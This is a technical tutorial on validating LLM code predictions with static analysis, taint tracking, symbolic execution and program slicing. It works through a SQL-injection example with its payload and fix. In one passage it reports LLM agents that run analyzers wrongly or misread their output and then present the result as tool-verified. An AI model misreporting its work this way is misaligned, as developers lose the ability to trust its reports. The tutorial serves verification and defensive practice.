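# Checking neural code predictions with static analysis, program slicing and rule-based validators

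## What it means to check a model's prediction with an outside tool

A neural code prediction is any output of a learned model about source code: a warning that a function is vulnerable, a guess at a variable's type, a description of what a method does, or new code. Most of these predictions now come from large language models (LLMs). Many are right, but the wrong ones are hard to pick out because they read just as well. Program-analysis tools that work by explicit rules can help test the predictions. A static analyzer derives facts about a program from its text, without running it. A rule-based validator, such as a type checker, a linter or a pattern matcher, accepts or rejects code by rules that people wrote in advance. Using these tools to check a model only works if one is clear about what their results prove.

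### Four kinds of prediction

*Neural Software Analysis* (Pradel and Chandra, 2020) illustrates the field with a tic-tac-toe program in Python. Its `Board` class has a method `mark_point(self, x, y, player_name)`, which puts a player's mark on the grid and returns whether the move completes a row. The program later calls `board.mark_point(y, x, active_player)`, with the coordinates swapped, and a bug-finding model flags that line. This prediction is a verdict, as is a security model's label of "vulnerable" or "safe" for a function or a line. The method has no type annotations, so another model predicts that it takes two integers and a string and returns a Boolean. An explanation of the method might be "records a move and reports whether it wins". When the programmer types `board.` and stops, a model suggests what comes next, which is a small piece of generated code.

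Some of these predictions are easier to test than others. Pradel and Chandra distinguish problems that have a well-defined criterion of correctness from problems where a developer must judge the result. For example, the rules of a type system determine whether an annotation is type-correct, but no rule determines whether a completion is the one the programmer wanted. Where a criterion exists, a tool can apply it after the model has answered. A grammar filters out suggestions that do not parse, and a type checker filters out types that do not fit. These filters catch only those errors, so the swapped call passes both, since it parses and `x` and `y` are both integers.

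### Why a good explanation is not evidence

LLM output usually includes reasons for the verdict, but plausible reasons don't show that the verdict is right, and a correct verdict can come with wrong reasons. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a C function as vulnerable but misidentified the flaw. The function's call to `strncpy`, which copies text, read past the end of its data. The model's explanation attributed the vulnerability to a later, harmless call to `sprintf` and described the `strncpy` call as good practice. A developer who followed that explanation would probably change the `sprintf` call and leave the vulnerability in place.

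The code itself can also mislead a model. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a function calls `cache_remove`, and an outdated comment beside the call suggests that it disposes of the whole entry. The call only deletes a key from an index. The model relied on the comment, concluded that the call frees the entry's memory, and reported a use-after-free (a use of memory that the program has already released) at the next access. The function does contain a use-after-free, so the verdict was correct, but the error occurs further down, after a real call to `free`, and the path the model described does not exist.

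People who sort incoming bug reports used to treat clear, well-organized writing as a hint of careful work. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* that this hint is no longer useful. Their main case is cURL, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. By mid-2025, about a fifth of the reports to its bug bounty program were low-quality AI output, and only around 5% of reports were valid. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in January 2026 that the program would end.

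An explanation is still useful because it refers to specific lines, variables and conditions that a tool can test. Ding and colleagues recommend treating all model output as a hypothesis and running deterministic checks on it before a person sees it.

### What makes a check external

A check is external if it reaches its result by a different route from the model's and does not rely on the model's account of the code. A second LLM that grades the explanation meets neither condition. In the `cache_remove` example, Hu and colleagues show that an LLM judge was misled by the same stale comment and accepted the explanation. A static analyzer ignores comments, so if it has the body of `cache_remove`, it finds no call to `free` there.

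The requirement not to rely on the model's account is easier to break than it looks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in an Android kernel driver. The code rejects any user-supplied value above 16, then uses the value as the bound of a loop that writes to a 16-element array. This limit does not prevent an overflow, because the code copies the value from a 64-bit integer into a 32-bit one, and a suitable negative number gets past the limit and becomes 17 when copied. An LLM might prepare a harness, a small test program that lets a static analyzer examine this piece of the driver alone. If the LLM assumes that the input lies between 0 and 16 and writes this into the harness, the analyzer will correctly find no overflow in the harness. That result depends on the LLM's assumption, and the driver will still have the bug.

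A check can also be unreliable when a model runs the tool and reports the result. Ding and colleagues describe agents that run an analyzer with the wrong arguments, or misread its output, and then write up the result as if the tool had verified it. A check should therefore take its result directly from the tool's output, never from a model's summary of it.

The same caution applies to tools. *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) points out that users have to trust a verifier that returns only a verdict. To address this, a verifier can also return a witness, which is an artifact that someone else can check without repeating the whole analysis. For a bug, the witness describes an execution path that leads to the error. For a proof of safety, it typically lists invariants, which are conditions that hold every time execution passes a given point.

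### Confirm, reject, undecided

An outside tool can confirm a model's prediction by showing that it is true, reject it by showing that it is false, or leave it undecided. A prediction stays undecided if, for example, the tool runs out of time, cannot parse the code, or finishes its analysis without settling the point.

How hard it is to confirm or reject a prediction depends on what the model predicted. One execution that triggers the error is enough to confirm "vulnerable"; in the driver, a well-chosen negative number triggers it. To reject "vulnerable", the tool has to rule out the error in every execution, so it must account for every value that a 64-bit integer can hold. For "safe", a single execution with the error rejects the prediction, while confirming it requires ruling out the error in all of them. Li and colleagues build this asymmetry into EVIDENT, their system for filtering an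 analyzer's warnings, which returns `not_a_bug`, `still_a_bug` or `unresolved`. `still_a_bug` means only that the analysis finished and could not exclude the error, so in the terms used here it is undecided, and EVIDENT keeps the warning for a person to inspect.

Software verification has used three results for years. In SV-COMP, the field's annual competition, separate programs called validators test each witness, and a validator can confirm it, refute it or fail to solve the task. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) sets out the competition's scoring. A correct proof of safety earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. A correctly reported violation earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 16. An unsolved task scores nothing. One mistake cancels sixteen correct answers of the same kind, so a verifier gains by answering only if it is right more than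 16 times in 17, or about 94% of the time. Few checks on LLM output need penalties that steep, but a check that never returns "undecided" is almost certainly giving some verdicts without enough evidence.

### Sound and unsound analysis

Part of the reason is mathematical. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a limit on deciding properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

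The argument also works for security errors. Suppose a tool could always decide whether a program ever writes past the end of a buffer. For any program A and any input, we could write a new program that runs A on that input inside a memory-safe interpreter and then deliberately overflows a buffer. The new program overflows a buffer if and only if A halts. The tool could therefore decide whether any program halts on any input, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm solves it.

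The theorem still allows a tool to settle many individual programs, provided it may give up on some or err in a chosen direction. Type checkers in statically typed languages test a different property, whether the program's text obeys the typing rules. An algorithm can decide this, but the checker rejects some programs that would have run without error.

An analyzer can be designed to err in one of two directions. Suppose an index is always either 2 or 9 when the program runs. An analyzer that over-approximates might record the index as anything from 2 to 9. That range includes every real value, so if the array has ten elements, the analyzer has proved that the access is safe. But if the program also divides by the index minus 5, the analyzer has to report a possible division by zero because 5 is in the range, even though the index is never 5. An analyzer that under-approximates might examine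 only runs where the index is 2. Any error it finds in those runs can really happen, but if the array has only eight elements, it misses the overflow at 9.

A sound analysis over-approximates all of a program's executions to prove that errors are absent. In the terminology of *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018), an unsound analysis may over-approximate some executions and under-approximate others. It can therefore raise false alarms and miss errors in the same run, so a large number of false alarms does not show that a tool is sound.

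"Sound" can have different meanings in tools' documentation. The table uses the more common one, in which a sound tool misses nothing of the kind it covers. NIST's *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, the rules of a tool evaluation run by the US standards institute, uses "sound" to mean that every finding is correct, whether the finding is "this place has the weakness" or "this place does not". The tool need not report on every place. Under that definition, an alert proves a bug, and a place without a finding is undecided.

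| The tool, for the weakness in question | What an alert proves | What silence proves |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Only that the tool could not rule the weakness out; it may be a false alarm | The weakness is absent, if the tool's stated assumptions hold for this program |
| Unsound | Nothing by itself; it becomes a confirmation if someone can reproduce the error from it | Nothing certain; the tool may have skipped the path that matters |
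| Has no rule for it | Nothing about this weakness; the alert concerns something else | Nothing |

A tool's result is conclusive only when the tool is sound and reports no problems, and few tools are sound without conditions. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by program-analysis researchers in Communications of the ACM, says they know of no realistic whole-program analyzer that avoids deliberate unsound choices. Typical analyzers over-approximate most of a language but leave out a few features that would ruin their precision or speed. The manifesto calls such tools "soundy". An analyzer for JavaScript may treat `eval`, which runs a string as code, as if it did nothing, unless it can work out the string in advance. Analyzers for Java often do something similar with reflection, which lets a program look up classes and methods by name while it runs. When a soundy tool reports no problems,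 how much that result shows depends on whether the program uses the omitted features, and large JavaScript programs nearly always contain some `eval`.

Coverage takes less work to check but is easier to forget. A type checker reports no error for the swapped tic-tac-toe coordinates because no typing rule concerns the order of two integers, so that result belongs in the bottom row. For security weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard numbered list of weakness types, helps match a prediction to a rule. Use-after-free, for instance, is CWE-416. Even a matching rule may be weak. Ding and colleagues note that CodeQL, GitHub's query-based analyzer, does not model the state of heap memory by default and can lose track of indirect calls. They conclude that it can confirm certain claims but cannot reliably refute complex ones.

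### Precision and recall

Most tools and all models make mistakes, so comparing them requires counting those mistakes. Suppose four of ten functions are vulnerable, and a model flags five functions, including three of the vulnerable ones. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable, here 3 out of 5, or 60%. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the model flagged, here 3 out of 4, or 75%. The two harmless functions it flagged are false alarms, and the vulnerable one it passed as safe is a false assurance.

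Either number is easy to raise on its own. A model that flags all ten functions has a recall of 100% but a precision of 40%. Suppose instead that a tool checks the five flagged functions and rejects two, one harmless and one vulnerable. Precision rises to 2 out of 3, about 67%, while recall falls to 2 out of 4. The check has hidden a real vulnerability, yet someone who looked only at precision would call it an improvement. Calculating either number also requires knowing which four functions are vulnerable. That knowledge has to come from an oracle, a source of truth independent of both the model and the tool, such as a working exploit or expert labels.

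### Who checks whom

There are three ways to combine a model with a tool. In the simplest, the model flags a function, proposes a type or writes a patch, and an analyzer or validator then confirms the output, rejects it or leaves it undecided.

The model can instead judge the tool's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) names false positives as a main reason developers ignore or abandon static analyzers, and several systems use an LLM to filter them out. LLift, built for the Linux kernel, has an LLM examine the analyzer's candidate bugs and discard those whose preconditions cannot hold. The model makes the final decision here, and when it discards an alert, it is making a neural code prediction that the code is safe. Nothing external has checked that prediction.

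The model and the analyzer can also use each other's output. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) lists systems in which an LLM supplies material for an analyzer. In IRIS, an LLM infers which functions bring in untrusted data and which are dangerous to pass it to, and the analyzer looks for paths between them. In KNighter, an LLM writes new checkers for the Clang Static Analyzer, a tool for C and C++. An analyzer's results can also be added to the model's prompt. In both directions, mistakes are passed on with the output. If the LLM leaves a dangerous function off its list, the analyzer has no rule for that function, so the lack of a warning about it doesn't show that the code is safe.

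## How static analyzers judge control flow, data flow and security patterns

The analysis a tool performs determines what its result proves. The Python function below runs when a visitor searches a website's list of users. `request` holds what the visitor sent, and `cursor` passes commands to the database.

```python
 1  def search(request, cursor):
 2      name = request.args.get("name")
 3      limit = int(request.args.get("limit"))
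 4      log = "start"
 5      if limit > 100:
 6          limit = 100
 7          log = "capped"
 8      q = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' LIMIT " + str(limit)
 9      print(log)
10      cursor.execute(q)
```

The function has an SQL injection vulnerability (CWE-89) because a visitor can change the database command by putting SQL into `name`. With the name `' OR '1'='1`, the condition in the command becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every user. A model that flags line 10 is therefore right. A static analyzer can detect the same vulnerability in a few mechanical steps, and most of its mistakes come from one of those steps.

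### Syntax trees and control-flow graphs

An analyzer first parses the code into a syntax tree, which records how the pieces fit together. For line 8, the top of the tree is an assignment, with `q` on one side and nested `+` operations on the other. The leaves include the fixed pieces of SQL and the variables `name` and `limit`. The tree does not show which lines can run after which.

A control-flow graph does. Allen (1970), in *Control Flow Analysis*, defined its nodes as basic blocks, which are straight runs of instructions with one entry and one exit. Its edges are the possible moves between blocks. The handler has three blocks:

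- A, lines 1 to 5, ends with the test. It leads to B if `limit` exceeds 100 and to C otherwise.
- B, lines 6 and 7, leads to C.
- C, lines 8 to 10, ends the function.

This graph leaves out errors. If the visitor sends `abc` as the limit, `int()` raises an exception and the function stops at line 3, so a fuller graph would have an edge from that line to the exit.

Block X dominates block Y if every path from the start of the function to Y goes through X. X postdominates Y if every path from Y to the end goes through X. In the handler, A dominates both other blocks. B does not dominate C, because execution can go straight from A to C. C postdominates A and B, so the query runs whether the test is true or false.

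Dominance is useful for checking explanations. A model might call some code safe because "the input is validated before the query". If that is true, the validation must dominate the query, but every path to the query must also leave the validation test by the safe branch. The test on line 5 dominates line 10 but can't prevent it from running, since both branches lead there. A test `if not valid(name):` just above line 8 would dominate the query with either `return` or `log = "bad name"` as its body, but only `return` would stop the query from running on an invalid name.

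### Which assignments can reach a line

An analyzer computes reaching definitions to find out where a value came from. A definition is a statement that assigns a value to a variable. According to the textbook quoted in Alphonce's (2020) compiler-course slides, a definition reaches a point if some path leads from the definition to that point without "killing" it. Another assignment to the same variable kills the definition.

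The calculation uses two sets for every line. IN holds the definitions that reach the start of the line, and OUT holds those that survive to its end. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois give the standard equations, shown here for a line *s* with predecessors *p*:

IN[*s*] = the union of OUT[*p*] over all predecessors *p*

OUT[*s*] = GEN[*s*] ∪ (IN[*s*] − KILL[*s*])

GEN is the definition that the line makes, and KILL is every other definition of the same variable. The table lists each definition by its line number, so 3 means the definition of `limit` on line 3. It omits the two parameters on line 1.

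| Line | GEN | KILL | IN | OUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | none | none | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | none | none | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 6, 7 |
| 8 | 8 | none | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| 9 | none | none | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| 10 | none | none | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 |

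Line 8 has two predecessors, line 5 (when the test fails) and line 7. The union of their OUT sets, {2, 3, 4} and {2, 6, 7}, is {2, 3, 4, 6, 7}. Of these, lines 3 and 6 define `limit`, so the number in the SQL string comes from one of those two lines. The value of `name` can only come from line 2.

One pass from top to bottom is enough here because the handler has no loop. In a loop, a later line is also a predecessor of an earlier one, so the analyzer starts with empty sets and applies the equations repeatedly until nothing changes. This process always ends because the sets can only grow and a program has a limited number of definitions. *A unified approach to global program optimization* (Kildall, 1973) presented a general flow-analysis algorithm and applied it to several compiler problems, including constant propagation, which finds variables whose value is fixed.

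Merging the sets loses information. IN for line 8 contains `limit` from line 3 and `log` from line 7, but no run combines them, because a run that passes line 7 has just passed line 6. An analysis that merges paths like this is path-insensitive. It takes little compute and covers every path in the graph, but it also includes combinations that can't occur.

The union also works only for questions about whether something can happen on at least one path. For a claim about all paths, such as "`name` has always been checked by this point", the analyzer must intersect the predecessors' sets instead.

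### Following untrusted data

Taint analysis uses data-flow analysis to find security problems. It marks outside data as tainted where the data enters the program (a source), follows it through the program, and reports an alert if it reaches a dangerous operation (a sink). If the data passes through an operation that makes it harmless (a sanitizer), the mark is removed.

In the handler, the source is the visitor's request and the sink is the command passed to `cursor.execute`. Line 2 makes `name` tainted. Line 8 joins `name` into `q`, so `q` becomes tainted, and line 10 passes `q` to the sink. The alert lists the path through lines 2, 8 and 10, which a person or a program can compare with a model's explanation.

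Analyzers have a separate taint analysis to handle steps like the one at line 8. CodeQL's *About data flow analysis* explains that ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. If `x` is untrusted and the program computes `y = x + 1`, that analysis stops tracking at `y`. Taint tracking adds edges for values derived from other values, including concatenated strings.

`limit` also comes from the visitor, but `int()` either returns an integer or raises an exception. An integer turned back into text contains only digits and perhaps a minus sign, so it can't close a quotation mark or add an SQL keyword. That makes `int()` a sanitizer for SQL injection, but it doesn't stop a visitor from sending −1, which passes the test on line 5 and which SQLite treats as no limit. A claim that an input has been sanitized can therefore be checked only if it names the weakness.

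A tool also needs a rule that treats `int()` this way. Semgrep is an analyzer whose rules look like fragments of the code they match. When a function's code is unavailable, its taint rules treat the result of a call as tainted if the arguments are. According to Semgrep, a rule's author can set an option to clear expressions it infers to be numeric, though missing type annotations often make that inference hard in Python. The author can also list `int(...)` as a sanitizer. If the author does neither, `limit` stays tainted. The assignment on line 6 doesn't change this, because the definition on line 3 still reaches line 8.

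The alert on line 10 would then be correct, but its explanation might be wrong. Matching only on the line number is therefore too loose a check. Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview* notes that the tool tracks every way in which taint can reach a sink but reports only one trace. That trace might run through `limit`, so someone who treats it as the only one could wrongly reject a model's claim about `name`.

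The variable `log` never becomes tainted, even though the visitor's number decides whether it holds "start" or "capped", because ordinary taint analysis follows data and does not track influence through branches. That is usually acceptable when checking for injection, but it can be a serious gap when checking for leaks of secret information.

### Four families of analyzer

**Syntax patterns.** The quickest tools examine only the syntax tree. Bandit, a security scanner for Python, builds a tree for each file and runs plugins on its nodes. Its B608 rule flags any SQL-like string that the program assembles from parts, so it would flag line 8. Bandit gives the finding low confidence by default, and medium confidence if the string appears inside a call to `execute` or `executemany`.

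B608 does not check where `name` came from. It would raise the same alert if line 2 were `name = "alice"`, or if the query contained only the harmless `limit`. Ding and colleagues attribute the false alarms of conventional tools to missing context and overly broad rules, and B608 has both problems. Its alert shows only that the code joins strings into SQL, so it does not confirm a model's report of an injection. However, the check takes almost no time and needs only a single file.

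**Data-flow queries.** CodeQL stores facts about a program, including a data-flow graph, in a database and runs queries on it. CodeQL's *Analyzing data flow in Python* describes ready-made classes for data arriving over the network and for executing SQL statements. A query that uses the network data as sources and the SQL execution as sinks would find the path from line 2 to line 10. A query can also define barriers, where the flow stops, and extra steps for flows that CodeQL's standard rules don't cover.

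The analysis takes more time and memory the further it follows the data. Local flow stays inside one function and is fast enough to compute for a whole database. Global flow crosses function boundaries, but it is much slower, uses much more memory and is less precise. Local flow is enough to find the problem in the handler. If line 10 instead called a helper in another file that ran the query, only global flow would find the problem.

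Semgrep's free Community Edition analyzes one function at a time, while the paid Pro version can follow taint across functions and, for some languages, across files. For analysis across files, Semgrep recommends at least 8 GB of memory per processor core. Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview* describes other limits. The engine treats every path as possible, does little pointer analysis, and is not guaranteed to be sound. It also ignores constructs it does not support instead of failing, so a clean result can mean that the tool skipped the relevant lines.

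**Inferred preconditions and postconditions.** Infer, an analyzer from Facebook, works out a contract for each function: what must hold before it runs (the precondition) and what holds afterwards (the postcondition). It can then analyze a call by using the contract, without going through the called function again. The original method, set out in *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction*, solves a puzzle of this form at each call:

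A ∗ ?M ⊢ B ∗ ?F

A is what the analyzer has established before the call, and B is what the called function requires. The symbol ⊢ means "implies", and ∗ means "and, in a separate part of memory". The analyzer must find M, the missing facts that would make the call possible, and F, the part of memory that the call leaves unchanged.

Infer's *Separation logic and bi-abduction* works through code that closes two resources, `r1` and then `r2`. The closing function requires an open resource and leaves it closed. The analyzer starts with no assumptions. The call on `r1` requires "`r1` is open", so the analyzer adds this missing fact, M, to the precondition. By the second call, the analyzer has established "`r1` is closed", but the call requires "`r2` is open". The analyzer adds that missing fact to the precondition too, and "`r1` is closed" carries over unchanged as F. The resulting contract requires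 both resources to be open and guarantees that both end up closed. Because ∗ puts them in separate parts of memory, the contract also rules out passing the same resource twice.

Infer can handle large programs because it analyzes them one function at a time. After a change, it only needs to reanalyze the changed code, which suits a model that proposes one patch after another. When Facebook released Infer as open source, it reported that its developers fixed around 80% of the issues the tool flagged in their code changes.

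Infer's current manual marks the bi-abduction checker as deprecated and names Pulse as its replacement. According to Infer's *Pulse*, the engine reports an error only if the conditions for it hold regardless of the function's input. In a Java example, one method creates a new `Person`, fetches that person's emergency contact, which is null because nobody set it, and reads the contact's address. Pulse reports a null dereference. Another method does the same with a `Person` that it receives as a parameter, and Pulse reports nothing, because the contact might exist. It keeps such an error as "latent" and reports it if a caller supplies values that trigger it. This makes alerts more credible, but it also means that the lack of an alert for a function analyzed on its own is weak evidence that the function is safe. A model's prediction that the function is unsafe may refer to a caller that nobody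 has written yet.

Symbolic execution, the most computationally demanding family of analyses, follows paths one at a time and keeps the conditions that are lost when paths are merged. *KLEE* (Cadar, Dunbar and Engler, 2008) presents a tool that runs C programs on symbols instead of concrete inputs. At each branch that could go either way, KLEE copies the program's state and follows both directions. Each copy carries a path condition, which lists what must be true of the input for execution to reach that point. At each dangerous operation, a constraint solver looks for an input that satisfies the path condition and causes an error.

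Suppose a C version of the handler used `limit` to index an array of 101 elements, and let L be the visitor's number. The test on line 5 creates two paths. On the path with L > 100, the program sets `limit` to 100, which is a valid index. On the path with L ≤ 100, `limit` equals L, and the solver searches for a value that is at most 100 but outside the range 0 to 100. It might return −1. KLEE saves that value as a test case that anyone can run on the ordinary compiled program.

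A saved test that triggers the error confirms the prediction, whether or not one trusts KLEE. KLEE is designed to have no false positives, but Cadar and colleagues report that bugs in the tool and programs that behave differently from run to run produced some. They ran it on 452 applications, with over 430,000 lines of code, and found 56 serious bugs. Three had been in Coreutils, the basic command-line tools of many Unix systems, for more than 15 years.

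The number of paths through a program limits symbolic execution. Twenty independent `if` statements allow more than a million paths. With memory capped at 1 GB, KLEE reached an average peak of 51,385 simultaneous states per Coreutils program, and solving constraints took up most of the time. The user sets the number and size of the symbolic inputs and can set a time limit. If KLEE finds no errors, the result covers only inputs within those sizes, and only if KLEE finished every path.

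angr does symbolic execution on compiled binaries, so it can examine a program without its source. It takes more shortcuts. angr's own list of "gotchas" explains that when the program writes to an address that depends on the input, the tool by default picks a single possible address and continues with that one. An overflow at one of the other addresses can go unnoticed.

The boundaries between the families are loose. The Clang Static Analyzer, for example, tracks taint during symbolic execution, as Clang's *Taint Analysis Configuration* describes.

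### Where analyzers lose the trail

Aliasing occurs when two names refer to the same object, so a change through one also changes what the other refers to. In C, the statement `*p = 5` changes whatever `p` points to. In lecture slides from UCSD, the equations for reaching definitions account for this by adding a new definition for every variable that `p` may point to. The analysis must also keep the old definitions unless `p` can point to only one place, so the sets of definitions grow and the results become less precise.

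Python has the same problem with lists and other objects. Suppose the handler keeps the pieces of its query in a list called `parts`, gives the list a second name `p`, appends the visitor's name through `p`, and joins `parts` into the SQL string. The vulnerability is still there. But Semgrep tracks taint per variable, not per object in memory, so even with a rule for appending, it would mark `p` as tainted but not `parts`.

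**Dynamic dispatch.** The code that `cursor.execute(q)` runs depends on the type of `cursor`, which the handler's text doesn't show. `cursor` could be a real database connection, a wrapper that checks the query first, or a dummy object for tests. An analyzer can consider every class with an `execute` method and risk false alarms, or follow only the targets it can work out and risk missing some. Pulse treats any C function-pointer call it can't resolve as a call to an unknown function.

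Programs often call library functions whose code the analyzer doesn't have. A library model is a hand-written description of what such a function does. Without one, tools fall back on default assumptions, which can lead to false alarms or missed problems, depending on the tool.

| Tool | What it does with a library call | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Without the function's code, treats the result as tainted if any argument is | False alarm when the function cleans its input |
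| CodeQL | Without the code or a model, has no edge to follow through the call | Missed flow |
| Infer (Pulse) | Without the code, discards what it had established about memory the function could change | Missed leak, or a false alarm on a branch that can't run |
| angr | Replaces common library functions with summaries written in Python | Wrong behavior where a summary is incomplete |

If the handler passed `name` through an unfamiliar function `clean()`, then by default Semgrep would probably produce an alert and CodeQL might not. The disagreement would not show whether `clean()` works, so someone has to read the function or write a model of it. Pulse's summary of a function lists the calls it skipped, which makes these gaps easy to find. A check that uses Pulse to reject a prediction should first search that list for important calls and return "undecided" if it finds one.

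Taint analysis can miss a flow even through an ordinary container. In an example from Semgrep, a Python program adds untrusted input to a set and later passes an element of the set to a sink. The basic rule finds nothing because it doesn't specify that `s.add(x)` puts `x` into `s`. The rule's author has to add that as a propagator, a pattern that describes how taint moves from one expression to another.

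Models often produce a single function without imports, helper functions or build files. Bandit and Semgrep can check a fragment as long as it parses. Infer needs the project's compile command, and KLEE needs code compiled to LLVM bytecode, a low-level format that compilers use internally. For C and C++, the code-review service CodeRabbit skips Infer if the repository has no compilation database, the file that records how to compile each source file.

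Parsing doesn't guarantee a useful result either. The handler parses, but it has no import showing that `request` belongs to a web framework. A rule that recognizes untrusted data by the framework's name may find no source on lines 2 and 3 and report nothing. One can add the import or write small stand-ins for the missing functions, but every stand-in is an assumption, and a wrong one can hide the bug, as the limit in the Android driver's harness did.

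### Choosing a tool by weakness type

The choice of analysis depends on which fact would confirm or refute the prediction. For an injection, that fact is where data flows, and for a use-after-free, it is the state of memory.

| Weakness | What the tool has to establish | Reasonable first choice | Silence is undecided if |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection, command injection, path traversal (CWE-89, 78, 22) | Untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation without cleaning | CodeQL, or a Semgrep taint rule | the data passes through other files, containers or libraries that the rules don't cover |
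| Hard-coded credentials (CWE-798) | The text contains a password or key | Bandit, or a Semgrep pattern | nothing in the variable's name or the text's format gives the secret away |
| Null dereference, memory leak, use-after-free (CWE-476, 401, 416) | The state of memory at a certain line | Infer, for the languages it supports | Infer skipped a relevant call, or the error depends on the caller |
| Out-of-bounds read or write that depends on arithmetic (CWE-125, 787) | Some input pushes an index or length out of range | KLEE for C source, angr for binaries | the tool ran out of time, or real inputs can be larger than the symbolic ones |
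| Missing authentication (CWE-306) | The project meant to protect this operation | None of these, without a rule written for the project | always |

The last row is a common case. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) used CodeQL to look for twelve types of weakness in Python code from seven AI tools. CodeQL found no instances of six types, and it had no query for three of those. Morkonda and colleagues asked GPT-4o to scan the code for all six, so those results are another model's predictions. CodeQL does have a query for SQL injection, one of the six, but the lack of findings alone doesn't show whether the code was free of SQL injection or the query missed it.

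A small experiment can help with that. Before relying on a tool's silence, run it on a copy of the code with a known flaw of the same type, placed so that the data takes a similar route. If the tool misses the planted flaw, its silence about the original is worth little. Then run it on a repaired copy. For the handler, the repair is to keep the visitor's data out of the SQL text and pass it separately:

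```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? LIMIT ?", (name, limit))
```

The database driver now treats `name` only as data, so B608 has no assembled string to flag. A Semgrep rule may still raise an alert, because a sink written as `execute(...)` covers every argument, including the harmless second one. The rule has to restrict the sink to the first argument, which holds the SQL text. Otherwise it raises the same alert for the vulnerable handler and the repaired one, and can't confirm a model's prediction about either.

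## Cutting the program down with slicing

Seven of the ten lines in the search handler affect the SQL command sent to the database. The other three choose and print a log message. Someone checking a report of SQL injection can ignore those three, and a model looking for injection should too. Program slicing finds the relevant lines by applying rules to the program's data flow and control flow.

### What a slice preserves

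A slice starts from a slicing criterion, which is a line and one or more variables whose values matter there. For the handler, the criterion is `q` at line 10. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) defines a slice using the program's state trajectory, a log of a run that lists each line as it executes, together with the value of every variable. A slice of the handler is what remains after deleting statements, provided that the log still shows the same values of `q` at line 10, in the same order, for every input on which the original program halts.

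By this definition, the whole program is a slice of itself, so the practical question is how much of it can be removed. Weiser showed that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, but data-flow analysis can approximate it. Slicers therefore tend to keep some unnecessary lines.

The condition about halting also means that a check on the slice may find an error that cannot occur in the full program. Suppose the handler converted an unrelated page number with `int()` before running the query. If a visitor sent `abc` as the page, the original would raise an exception before reaching the database, but the slice, which omits that line, would run the query.

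### Following dependences backward

*Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (Horwitz, Reps and Binkley, 1990) uses a definition that is easier to compute, in which the slice for a variable at some point contains all statements that might affect its value there. Those statements are easy to collect from a program dependence graph, which has a node for each statement and edges for data dependence (one statement uses a value that another set) and control dependence (whether a statement runs depends on a branch). The algorithm starts at the criterion and follows the edges backward until it reaches no new statements.

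For `q` at line 10, it goes like this:

1. Line 10 uses `q`, which line 8 sets. Add line 8.
2. Line 8 uses `name` and `limit`. The definitions that reach it are on lines 2, 3 and 6. Add all three.
3. Lines 2 and 3 use `request`, a parameter on line 1. Add line 1.
4. Line 6 runs only if the test on line 5 succeeds. Add line 5.
5. Line 5 uses `limit` from line 3, which is already in the slice. Stop.

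```python
 1  def search(request, cursor):
 2      name = request.args.get("name")
 3      limit = int(request.args.get("limit"))
 5      if limit > 100:
 6          limit = 100
 8      q = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' LIMIT " + str(limit)
10      cursor.execute(q)
```

Lines 4, 7 and 9 are gone. The slice still has the lines about `limit` because they affect the text of `q`, even though `limit` can't cause an injection here. Slicing is broader than taint analysis, so a slice can include lines that have nothing to do with the vulnerability.

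This is a backward slice. A forward slice contains the statements that the criterion may affect. The forward slice from `limit` at line 3 contains lines 3 and 5 to 10. It includes the `print` on line 9 because the test on line 5 decides which message the program prints. Ordinary taint analysis misses that influence. In *SLICEMATE*, Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025) associate backward slices with debugging and forward slices with working out what a change might affect.

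Both examples are static slices, which cover all possible runs, whereas a dynamic slice covers only one. If a visitor asks for 20 results, line 6 never executes, and the dynamic slice for `q` has only lines 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10. *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (Tip, 1994) treats this distinction as important. It matters for checking because a dynamic slice can help explain a crash that someone has reproduced, but it can't support a claim that code is safe.

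### Why calls need two passes

Following edges backward works well inside one function but can add unrelated code to the slice at calls. Suppose line 2 passes the visitor's name through a helper, `tidy()`, and a page for editing articles passes titles through the same helper. A simple backward search goes from `name` into the body of `tidy`, reaches its parameter, and then continues to every place that calls `tidy`, so the article page ends up in the slice for the search query. No run could produce that dependence, because a call that starts on the article page doesn't return to the search page.

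Horwitz and colleagues call this problem, keeping track of which call led into a function, the chief difficulty of slicing across functions. They join the graphs of all the functions into a system dependence graph and add a shortcut at each call, now usually called a summary edge. It runs from an argument directly to the call's result if the result may depend on that argument. Their algorithm then makes two passes:

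- Pass 1 follows edges backward within a function and up into its callers. It crosses other calls by the shortcuts and never enters the called function.
- Pass 2 starts from everything in pass 1 and goes down into the called functions. It never goes back up to a caller.

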